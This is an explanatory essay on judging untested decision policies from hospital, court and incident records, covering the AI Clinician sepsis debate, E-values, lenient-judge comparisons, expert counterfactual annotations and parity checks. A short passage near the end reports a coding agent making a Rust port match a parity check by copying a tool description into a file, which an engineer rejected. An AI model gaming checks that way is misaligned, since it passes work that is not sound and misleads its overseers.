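Hospitals and courts keep detailed records of decisions that people made for reasons, not at random. Researchers in both fields have used these records to judge policies that nobody had followed, as a company would do with its incident logs.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by an infection. Intensive care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a system that recommends doses of both.

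The researchers built the system from the records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to three days of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements to sort patients at each step into 750 groups, or states. Combining five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, and used these counts to build a model of how patients respond to treatment. An algorithm then used the model to find the action with the best expected result in each state, where survival scored 100 and death −100. The researchers excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, which kept the system to treatments that doctors had used.

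The researchers evaluated the AI Clinician's policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units, using a form of self-normalised weighting. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. The system would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the system's recommendations.

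A value of 84.5 is surprisingly high. It would correspond to a death rate of just under 8% if the model did not discount later results, and the small discount makes the implied rate even lower. The actual rate in these hospitals was 16.4%. The estimate therefore implies that adjusting two familiar treatments would more than halve deaths from sepsis, although Komorowski and colleagues point out that attempts to develop new treatments had failed for 10–15 years.

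### How many patients the estimate depends on

Weighted estimates depend mostly on patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted these patients for a similar sepsis policy in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were co-authors. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients at every step.

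For the AI Clinician, the researchers softened the policy so that it took its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. Every patient then had some weight, but this helps less than it seems to. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients match the policy at every step and have a weight of 1, while the other 990 differ from it once. If the 1% is spread evenly, each alternative action has a probability of about 0.0004, roughly 1/2,400 of the recommended action's 99%. If the doctors' propensities are similar, each of the 990 patients has a weight of about 1/2,400. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate, is then

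(10 + 990/2,400)² / (10 + 990/2,400²) = 10.8

The estimate uses all 1,000 patients but is about as precise as one based on 11 patients. This is why *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends reporting the effective sample size with every such estimate.

The few patients whose treatment matches the policy may also be unusual. With one estimator, Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy. The only patients who matched it had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with.

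The low death rate among patients who received roughly the recommended doses is weak evidence that the recommendations were right, for a similar reason. Gottesman and colleagues found that deaths rose as the actual dose moved away from the one their own policy recommended. But they found the same pattern for a policy of random doses and for a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses will appear to be right.

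Treatment recommendations can be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. The AI Clinician's creators built 500 models from different sortings and chose the one with the best worst-case estimate. Choosing this way favours models that scored well by chance. Testing the chosen model on patients from other hospitals corrects for this, but not for a bias present in both sets of records.

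### The dispute over the policy

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed a similar oddity in the original paper's own results. In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than what the doctors did. They argued that the evaluation was unfair to doctors in hard cases. If a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something else.

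They also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and this version recommended no treatment.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the estimate for giving no drugs reflected only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same effect did not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a small part of the data and a single hand-picked patient.

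The objection to the re-run is fair, since the re-run shows what a different model would have recommended. The defence of the score is less convincing. A policy can be very different from giving no drugs and still get its score from a few patients who would have done well anyway. According to the reply, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is reasonable overlap for one decision but very little for a whole stay. Even if doctors had a 50% chance of matching the policy at each step, only about one patient in 8,000 would match it for 13 steps.

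According to the reply, simulated patients died at almost exactly the real rate, 22.47% compared with 22.5%. But those simulations used the doctors' policy, for which there was plenty of data, so they do not show that the model was accurate for the AI Clinician's choices.

Komorowski and colleagues described their system as a proof of concept that was far from ready for use on patients. *Arise fluids* (2026) reports that researchers later stopped the largest randomised trial of restricting fluids in early septic shock because it was unlikely to show a benefit, and that the trial found no reduction in deaths. The trial did not test individually chosen doses, so it does not refute the AI Clinician, but it makes a halving of deaths less plausible.

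### Reasons missing from the record

Even with perfect overlap, an estimate can be wrong if something missing from the record affects both the choice of action and the result. This is called unmeasured confounding. For example, a doctor may give a stronger treatment because a patient looks worse in a way that nobody writes down. If such patients also die more often, the treatment will look harmful even when it helps.

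For engineers the bias may well run the other way, because they tend to roll back when a release already looks guilty. Suppose a company has 100 incidents that look identical in its logs. In half of them, a colleague has told the engineer about an obvious fault in the new release. These incidents are easy to resolve, and here a rollback and a restart work equally well:

| | Release looks guilty | Cause unclear |
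|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Engineer rolls back | 40 | 10 |
| Engineer restarts | 10 | 40 |
| Quick recovery after either action | 90% | 40% |

Of the 50 rollbacks in the log, 40 (36 + 4) led to a quick recovery, compared with 25 (9 + 16) of the 50 restarts. Rollbacks seem to have a 30-percentage-point advantage, although they worked no better than restarts in any kind of incident. Weighting can't correct this because the log doesn't record what the colleague said, so every incident seems to have a propensity of 0.5.

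Researchers can't measure a hidden reason, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. A common measure is the E-value, which the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the ratio of the two success rates, or its inverse if it is below 1. In the example it is 80% / 50% = 1.6, so the E-value is 2.58. A hidden reason could explain the whole difference if it were 2.58 times as common among rollbacks as among restarts and made quick recovery 2.58 times as likely. If one of these ratios is lower, the other has to be higher. In the table, guilty-looking releases are four times as common among rollbacks (80% compared with 20%) and make recovery 2.25 times as likely, which is enough to explain the difference.

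Someone who knows the work has to judge whether such a reason exists, because the E-value can't show that. Engineers would probably say that a colleague's warning can easily quadruple the chance of a rollback.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used similar methods on the narrower question of when doctors treating septic shock should add a second drug, vasopressin. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low, and doctors usually begin with the drug norepinephrine. The researchers trained a model on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested the resulting rule mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

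The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, and it would have started the drug at lower doses of norepinephrine than doctors did. Weighted importance sampling, the kind of method used for the AI Clinician, put the rule 31 points ahead of the doctors, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. On a further 628 patients from the Californian hospitals, the estimate was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

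These points are hard to interpret. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive-care doctors, explains that the model gained one point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 if the patient died. Ignoring other rewards, a patient who moved to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scored the same as one who died after 44 hours.

In the second analysis, the researchers compared hours in which care matched the rule with hours in which it didn't, using weights to adjust for recorded differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). But of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors also started it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

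Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. The usual approximation for a common outcome such as death in this study takes the square root of the odds ratio, which gives a risk ratio of 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, and

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

The same calculation for the weaker end of the interval gives 1.27, so an even milder hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, list several such factors that the study did not record, including whether patients received suitable antibiotics and whether doctors had treated the source of the infection. Good units may well do these things promptly and also start vasopressin early.

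Among other checks for hidden bias, the researchers tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered hour instead of an even-numbered one, which it should not affect. They found no clear link. This makes some errors in the analysis less likely, but the test would probably not detect bias from a factor such as prompt antibiotics. The main result, the link with mortality, was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight.

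Murray and colleagues also consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence suggests. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The 0.90 from OVISS is within that interval, so it is consistent with the trials. The trials also didn't test this timing rule, which might work better than giving the drug to broad groups of patients.

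### When a high E-value is misleading

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports a result that looked much safer than the one from OVISS. Rhee, who works at a medical AI company, trained models to choose drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Weighting left an effective sample size of only about 94 patients (0.21%), so Rhee relied on a method that fits a model of each policy's expected results. One version found a small but highly significant improvement of 0.0101 over the doctors, with an E-value of 18.37.

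The score in this study depended mainly on how disabled patients were after three months, which is closely related to how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's result from information available before treatment and scored only the difference between the actual and predicted results. The improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

In theory, this adjustment should have changed nothing, because it subtracts an amount fixed before treatment and so lowers the expected score of both policies equally. The large change suggests that the original model had not adjusted properly for severity, even though severity was in the record. An E-value doesn't cover that kind of error. Rhee's E-value was also unusual because it was calculated from the improvement divided by its standard error. It therefore reflects the precision of the estimate as well as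 its size, and isn't comparable with the 1.46 in OVISS.

A company could run the same check on its incident logs by predicting each incident's recovery time from the first alert and scoring only the difference between the actual and predicted times. If the agent's estimated advantage over the engineers then disappears, the company should distrust the original estimate.

### Trials after the estimates

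Joshi and colleagues recommend using silent trials as well as estimates from records to select and improve models before a randomised trial. For sepsis, progress to randomised trials has been slow. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment, showed doctors the AI Clinician's advice for 24 scenarios taken from old records, so it could not measure any effect on patients.

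Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of the OVISS rule either. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that plans to randomly assign 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. The timing depends on norepinephrine dose, not on the OVISS rule, and the main aim is to test whether hospital software can keep the two groups' treatment distinct. The pilot may still help show whether starting earlier is a good idea.

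### Judges and missing outcomes

Courts have a similar problem with defendants awaiting trial. A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study also determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

A judge may jail a defendant because of something noticed in the courtroom that isn't in the file. Jailed defendants could therefore be riskier than released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record. Researchers who assume that the two groups would have behaved alike could then overrate an algorithm that proposed releasing the jailed defendants.

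The researchers' solution uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 |
| Released and missed court | 18 | 10 |

The lenient judge released 20 more people, and eight more missed court. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then about 40% of the borderline defendants (8 of 20) miss court when released. No one could have calculated this rate from the strict judge's records alone.

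The same data can test an algorithm. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and picks the 20 riskiest to jail as well, which leaves 70 free and matches the strict judge's release rate. The court knows how all 90 behaved. If 11 of the 20 missed court, then seven of the remaining 70 did, compared with 10 for the strict judge. This method, called contraction, doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

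However, contraction can't evaluate a proposal to release any of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also tests the algorithm in combination with the lenient judge, who chose those 10. If that judge is unusually good at spotting risky defendants, the algorithm will get some of the credit.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to about 758,000 defendants in New York City. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom an algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. In one simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime (here mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

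Those two figures are less certain than a result from contraction, because the simulation released some people whom judges had jailed and estimated their outcomes from those of similar defendants who were released. But comparisons based on lenient judges also favoured the algorithm, so hidden reasons probably don't explain the whole advantage.

### Could an on-call rota do the same?

An on-call rota also assigns cases to people who make different choices. Suppose one engineer rolls back in 60 of 100 incidents and another in 30 of 100, and that 75 of the first engineer's incidents recover quickly compared with 69 of the second's. The estimated effect of a rollback in the incidents where the choice depended on who was on call is

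(0.75 − 0.69) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. A colleague's warning about a guilty release would not bias this comparison if both engineers were equally likely to receive such warnings.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The two engineers must handle similar incidents, which is unlikely if one works nights or always covers release days. A company could compare only shifts at similar times, but engineers also swap shifts and hand difficult incidents to specialists, so it should use the original rota and not the name on the final report. The engineers must also differ only in how often they roll back. If the first is also faster at diagnosis, the calculation will count the benefit of that speed as an effect of rollbacks. This is probably the hardest assumption to defend, because an engineer does much more during an incident than choose between two actions. Finally,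 the first engineer should be willing to roll back whenever the second would. Otherwise the calculation mixes incidents where only the first engineer would roll back with incidents where only the second would.

The 20-point estimate is also very imprecise. With 100 incidents per engineer, its standard error is about 21 points, and reducing that to five would take about 1,800 incidents per engineer. To learn about the agent, the company would then keep only the incidents in which the agent proposed a rollback, leaving even fewer.

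Contraction doesn't transfer directly to rollbacks either. It works in court because a defendant in jail can't skip the trial, so the result of jailing someone is known. If the agent proposes a restart instead of an engineer's rollback, nobody knows what the restart would have done.

Reviewing changes before release is a closer match, because a change that never goes live can't cause an outage. A company could randomly assign changes to lenient and strict reviewers, then ask the agent which of the lenient reviewers' approved changes it would have blocked. Since the company already knows which of those changes caused outages, it could check whether the agent would prevent more outages than the strict reviewers do while blocking the same number of changes. Random assignment should be fairly easy, since any qualified reviewer can take the next change in the queue.

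## Combining reviewers' judgements with logged results

Comparing the engineers on a rota helps only with actions that some of them take. If nobody on the team ever rolls back the payments service, an experienced engineer may still have a fair idea of what a rollback would have done. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) proposed asking experts for the missing results and adding their answers to the estimate.

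Each answer is a counterfactual annotation, a reviewer's estimate of the result an untaken action would have had, such as "A rollback would have had a 70% chance of ending the errors within half an hour." "The rollback was correct" doesn't qualify because it doesn't include the result the reviewer expected.

### Why an annotation is not another record

Adding each annotation to the log as if it were one more incident can give a wrong estimate even when the annotation is right, as Tang and Wiens show with a small example. Put in terms of incidents, half are easy and recover quickly whatever anyone does, and the other half are hard and never recover quickly. Every way of deciding therefore has a success rate of 0.5. The engineers always restart, and their log contains one easy incident and one hard one. The agent would roll back in the easy incident and restart in the hard one.

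Weighting can't evaluate this agent from the log alone, because the propensity of a rollback is zero. Now an expert says, correctly, that a rollback would have worked in the easy incident. If the company adds this as a third record, easy incidents seem to have one restart and one rollback. The rollback's propensity looks like 0.5, so its weight is 2, and the estimate is

(0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3

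The three terms are the easy restart, the annotated rollback and the hard restart. The agent would not have chosen the easy restart. The estimate is too high because easy incidents now make up two thirds of the records but only half of all incidents.

Tang and Wiens repair this by splitting each incident's weight between the fact and the annotation, so that every incident still counts once. Suppose the real restart gets a share α of the easy incident, and the annotated rollback gets the rest, 1 − α. The rollback's propensity in easy incidents then also becomes 1 − α, and the easy incident contributes

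α × (0 / α) × 1 + (1 − α) × (1 / (1 − α)) × 1 = 1

The hard incident contributes 0, so the average is 0.5. This works for any α between 0 and 1.

With equal shares and an annotation for every untaken action, the method becomes very simple. If the agent makes one proposal per incident, each incident contributes the real result where the proposal matched the engineer's action and the annotation where it did not. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, the agent matched the engineers in 600, and 540 of those recovered. If reviewers give the other 400 proposals an average success rate of 60%, the estimate is

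(540 + 400 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 78%

The log alone only showed that the agent's success rate was between 54% and 94%. Adding the reviewers' annotations gives a single estimate, but any average error in them carries over to it in proportion to the share of mismatches. If the reviewers are 10 points too optimistic, the estimate is 4 points too high.

Tang and Wiens tested the method on a simulator of sepsis patients, where they could calculate the true value of each treatment policy on a scale from −1 to 1:

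| Method | Typical error | Correlation with the true ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Annotations added as ordinary records | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Split weights, annotations assume the new policy continues | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Split weights, annotations assume the old policy takes over | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| The same, after a correction for that assumption | 0.028 | 0.98 |

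The last three rows differ because treatment takes several steps. To judge a new policy, an expert would have to predict how the patient would do if the new policy also chose every later treatment. A doctor would find it more natural to assume that colleagues choose the later treatments, and even annotations made under that assumption reduced the error.

The annotations came from the simulator's own values, not from doctors, and the researchers added noise to them or removed some to see how well the method still worked. The experiment shows what good annotations could do, but it didn't test whether people can provide them.

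### Letting real results correct the reviewers

Real annotations will contain errors. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, looked for a way to use them without passing the errors on. They started from the doubly robust estimator, which corrects a model's predictions with logged results, and compared three ways of adding annotations to it. The one they recommend uses annotations only in the model:

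1. Train a model of results on real results and annotations together, using a separate part of the log.
2. Average the model's predictions for the actions the agent would take.
3. Correct this average using only real results, by comparing them with what the model predicted for the same incidents.

In the earlier log of 100 error spikes, the engineers rolled back with a propensity of 0.2, and the agent would always have rolled back. Suppose that rollbacks work 72% of the time but overconfident reviewers have pushed the model's prediction up to 90%. On average, such a log contains 20 rollbacks, of which 14.4 work, while the model predicts 18. Each rollback has a weight of 5, so the correction is

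5 × (14.4 − 18) / 100 = −0.18

and the estimate is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72, which is right. Under Tang and Wiens's method with equal shares, the reviewers' error would remain in the 80 incidents where the engineers restarted, and the estimate would average 0.86.

Biased annotations still cause some error in the estimate, because the correction is right only on average. The log in the earlier example contained 25 rollbacks, more than expected by chance, and 18 of them succeeded. With a prediction of 90%, the correction would be −0.225 and the estimate 0.675. A chance surplus of rollbacks distorts the estimate more when the prediction is further from the truth.

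The table shows how annotation quality affects the estimate. The first three rows apply when the engineers sometimes take the action and the company knows how often.

| Annotations | Used only in the model | Used in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Right on average | Right on average |
| Biased | Right on average, but may vary more | Wrong on average |
| Noisy but unbiased | Right on average, but may vary more | Right on average, but may vary more |
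| Any, for an action the engineers never take | Only as good as the annotations | Only as good as the annotations |

The last row, with no overlap, is the case that made annotations attractive, because they can fill the gap in the log. But the method can't check the annotations there. The correction is zero, so the estimate stays at 0.90, although the true value is 0.72.

In two health simulators, Mandyam and colleagues found that biased annotations increased the error much more than noisy ones did. This suggests that optimism shared by all of a company's reviewers would do more harm than frequent disagreement among them. The researchers also used real hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. OpenAI's o1 model predicted each patient's potassium level after a dose that the patient had not been given. With 100 such annotations, the recommended method had the lowest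 error of the methods tested, and Tang and Wiens's method had the highest.

### When an annotation is worth its cost

If experts' time is limited, a company has to choose which untaken actions they should annotate. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied this choice for the method that uses annotations only in the model. For one action in one kind of incident, a first annotation does not increase the error if

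d² ≤ (1 − p) × (v × (n + 1)/n − e)

Here d is the average error of the person or model providing the annotation, p is the engineers' propensity to take the action, and n is the number of real results available for training the model. The variance of those results is v, and e is the amount by which the annotations' variance exceeds v. The annotation has to remove more randomness than it adds bias. This is harder when the engineers often take the action, there are many real results, or the annotations vary widely.

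Suppose again that rollbacks work 72% of the time, so v is about 0.2, and that p is 0.2 and n is 10. If annotations vary as much as real results, e is 0 and d can be as large as 0.42. A reviewer who on average puts the chance of success at 30% would be just good enough for one annotation. The limit can be this lenient because a single annotation hardly changes a model that already has ten real results. If the annotations have twice the variance of real results, the limit on d falls to 0.13.

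Further annotations from the same source can have a different effect from the first. Xiang and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| Average error of the source | Annotations have less than twice the variance of real results | Annotations have more than twice that variance |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Each annotation helps | The first ones do harm, but a large batch may help |
| Large | Annotations help up to a certain number, then do harm | Each annotation does harm |

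A reviewer's bias d counts as large when d² exceeds (1 − p) × (v + e) / (2n). In the rollback example with e = 0, this threshold is a bias of about 9 percentage points. For a reviewer who is 20 points too pessimistic, and so over the threshold, three annotations are best, and seven or more are worse than none. These rules treat each action separately. In the full problem, annotations of different actions in the same situation affect one another, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to allocate the budget.

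In a synthetic clinical test with four sources of annotations, the algorithm reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with using no annotations. The reduction was 10.77% in a test built from the records of an online mathematics tutor, where three language models predicted how long students would take to answer questions. Because these figures are for squared errors, the typical error fell by only about 11% and 6%, respectively. A 26% longer log would improve the estimate about as much as the algorithm did in the clinical test. A simpler rule, buying whichever annotation offered the largest gain for its cost, did almost as well on the education data, reducing the mean squared error by 10.6%.

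These figures also depend on the researchers knowing how biased and noisy each source is. When they estimated this from a pilot, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. But the pilot used 20 annotations from each source for every action in every situation. In the clinical test, that comes to 40,000 pilot annotations to decide where to place at most 1,000. A company would need a method that takes far fewer annotations to learn how good its reviewers are.

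### Annotations written by language models

Language models are cheap enough to annotate a whole log. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used five models to predict patients' potassium or sodium levels after doses the patients had not received. A fixed formula then scored each predicted level by how close it was to the normal range.

Before using the models this way, the researchers tested them on doses that patients had received. The models predicted whether the next measurement would be below, within or above the normal range. Their weighted F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, were 0.79–0.89 for potassium and 0.74–0.81 for sodium.

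The researchers then used records of one group of patients to estimate the average result in another group. The annotations helped most where the two groups' treatment overlapped least, with low doses in one and high doses in the other, reducing the typical error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. Between women and men, who were treated nearly the same, the error was already close to zero, and some models' annotations brought no improvement. The gains levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging two models' answers was no better than using the best model alone.

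Potassium is a favourable case because the researchers chose routine treatments with fairly predictable effects and needed only one number from each prediction. A model that can predict the effect of 40 units of potassium may be unable to predict the effect of a rollback on a half-finished data migration. The study's estimator also relied entirely on the model's predictions, without a separate correction from real results.

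Adding such predictions to a log and counting them as real results will usually make confidence intervals too narrow. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods for calculating intervals when some of the data are synthetic. CP-Gen calculates an interval for a single starting situation. It pairs real case histories with synthetic ones that begin the same way, and uses the differences between their results to set the interval's width. DR-PPI calculates an interval for the average over all situations. It uses real results to correct the synthetic ones, much as the doubly robust estimator corrects a model.

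The intervals, unlike those from earlier methods, consistently contained the true value in simulations of inventory management, robotics and sepsis treatment, and on real hospital records. They were also at least as narrow as reliable intervals based only on real data. Both methods reweight real histories to resemble those the target policy would produce, so they still depend on overlap between the two.

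### What real experts have estimated

Xiang and colleagues leave tests with human annotators in real settings to future work, and nobody appears to have run one of these estimators on real experts' annotations and compared the result with a known answer. But Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in Pittsburgh, collected expert estimates of this kind on a large scale for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, a study of patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped. Many died after doctors withdrew life support because recovery seemed unlikely, so nobody could learn whether the doctors had been right.

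The researchers presented 1,431 deaths to 38 experts from several countries, and three or four experts usually reviewed each case. The cases included patients who had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, because doctors might have limited their treatment too. Each expert privately estimated the probability that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose one of seven ranges, from "no chance" through "trivial" (up to 1%) to "more likely than not". In a pilot, this scale had worked better than a slider or a plain percentage.

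The experts gave 4,381 estimates in 1,032 hours, or about 14 minutes each. They all put the chance of recovery below 1% in 36% of the cases, and at 1% or more in 16%. In the other 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%, a threshold that matters to doctors deciding whether to continue treatment. The experts also knew that these patients had died, so hindsight bias may have lowered their estimates.

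To test the experts against real outcomes, the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes. This is a good idea, but a sample of only survivors can't fully measure whether the experts' probabilities are accurate. Even a forecaster with accurate probabilities would give some eventual survivors a 5% chance of survival, and would look too pessimistic if the sample left out the patients given the same chance who died.

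Shen, Huang and colleagues later used the estimates to train models that predict recovery (*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, 2026). They used the Brier score to measure accuracy on patients with known outcomes. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

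| Model | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on known outcomes | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderately fitted to the experts | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strongly fitted to the experts | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The model that agreed best with the experts did worse on known outcomes than a constant prediction of 50% would have. A model can therefore agree closely with experts about untaken actions and still be badly wrong about cases that can be checked. The experts may still have been right, because doctors tend to withdraw life support from the patients who seem least likely to recover, and the model may have lacked the information to tell these patients from the others.

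### A review form for infrastructure proposals

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of annotation on infrastructure changes. The form described here is an inference from the medical studies and the statistics. It replaces "correct" and "incorrect" with a probability of recovery within a set time. For the checkout incident, it could ask:

- If the team had rolled back the release at 14:05 and the on-call engineer had handled everything afterwards, what is the probability that payments would have been back to normal by 14:35 and stayed normal for a day?
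- What is the probability if the team had restarted the servers at 14:05 instead?
- For each action, what is the probability of lasting damage, such as lost orders?
- Which missing fact would change your answers most?

The first question specifies who takes over because reviewers would otherwise make different assumptions about the later steps. If the company plans to let the agent handle whole incidents alone, these answers will be somewhat biased, as in the sepsis simulator. The form should hide the engineer's action, how the incident ended, and which action the agent proposed. Tang and Wiens point out that annotators don't need to know what the new policy would do, and not knowing makes it harder for them to favour or punish it.

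Elmer's seven ranges are a reasonable starting point, but their fine steps near zero suit the damage question better than the recovery question. A 0.5% chance of losing orders is very different from a 5% chance, but few decisions depend on whether recovery was 62% or 65% likely.

The question about the restart also lets the company score its reviewers, because the restart really happened. Suppose a reviewer gives ten past actions an 80% chance each and seven of them worked. The Brier score is

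(7 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.22

Estimating a 70% chance of success every time, the rate at which such actions work, would have scored 0.21, slightly better than the reviewer's estimates. The sample should include failed and successful actions in their real proportions.

The company can then correct for the reviewers' average error. In the 400 incidents where the agent and the engineers disagreed, the engineers' actions worked 55% of the time. Suppose reviewers who did not know the results estimated 65% for those actions and 70% for the agent's proposals. If they overestimated both by 10 points, the proposals would have worked 60% of the time, and the agent's overall success rate would be 78%. If they overestimated only the engineers' actions, it would be 82%.

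The scores can't show which of these is true, because the engineers may have had unrecorded reasons for rejecting the agent's proposals. Accurate predictions for restarts are therefore only limited evidence that predictions for rollbacks are accurate. The company could learn more by choosing between the two actions at random, as in the earlier example of 40 incidents. If reviewers estimate the results of both actions for each incident, about 20 rollbacks and 20 restarts will have real results to compare with the estimates. With so few, the average error for each action would be uncertain by about 10 points, so the check would catch only large errors.

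Engineers will never take some of the proposed actions, and for those the company has only the reviewers' judgements. It should report how much of the agent's estimated success rate depends on these judgements alone.

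## Running the proposal in a replica, a simulator or a small trial

A reviewer can find out whether the old checkout version can read the current data by having an engineer run it on a spare machine with a copy of that data. Tests like this range from previewing a change without making it to carrying out a few proposals for real. A test that more closely resembles the real action usually provides more information about the result, but it also takes more resources or carries more risk.

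### Previewing the change

The test that takes the least work is a dry run. In Terraform, a tool that sets up infrastructure from text files, this is the "plan" step. Terraform reads the files, looks up what currently exists at the cloud provider, and compares the two. It then lists everything it would create, change, replace or delete, without making any of those changes.

Terraform's plan can show consequences that someone reading only the edit could easily miss. For example, some settings can't be changed on an existing database, so a one-word edit may lead Terraform to delete the database and create a new one.

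A Terraform plan without errors can still fail when someone applies it. The provider checks some things only when it receives the real request, such as whether the account has permission or has reached its limit on servers. Someone may also change the system by hand after the plan is made. If the work fails halfway, Terraform doesn't undo the finished steps, which can leave the system in a state nobody planned.

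A change can also go through exactly as planned and still cause an outage. Removing a third of the servers may be safe at three in the morning and cause an outage at the busiest hour, though the plan is the same. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system that Google's agents use to support dry runs, so that people and software can predict the outcome of an action and how far any damage could spread. A dry run is better suited to predicting how far damage could spread than to predicting the outcome, because it shows which machines a change would touch but sends them no traffic.

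### Copying live traffic

In a parity check, a company sends a new version copies of real requests while the existing version still answers the users. Software compares the two sets of answers, then discards the new ones. The new version must not be able to charge cards or send emails, or customers would be charged or emailed twice. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences such as timestamps.

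Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting the core of the interface through which customers and Anthropic's own apps reach its Claude models. The new version had to behave like the existing Python one. Claude wrote a first version in the programming language Rust in about a week, but establishing that the two matched was harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic therefore used the existing interface as the standard, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences.

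Hutchison (2026), in *Reading List*, describes a fix in which an agent made the Rust version match by copying a tool description into a file. An engineer rejected the patch because the Rust version still needed to fetch such descriptions from the service that supplied them. The copy would presumably have gone out of date as soon as the service changed its description, but a parity check would have found nothing wrong until then.

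Parity therefore does not show whether the code is worth keeping. A parity check also uses the old version as the standard, so it misses any old bug that the new version repeats and counts a fix as an error. It covers only the requests that arrived during the test. If one request in a million depends on a quirk, a check of a million requests has a 37% chance of including no such request.

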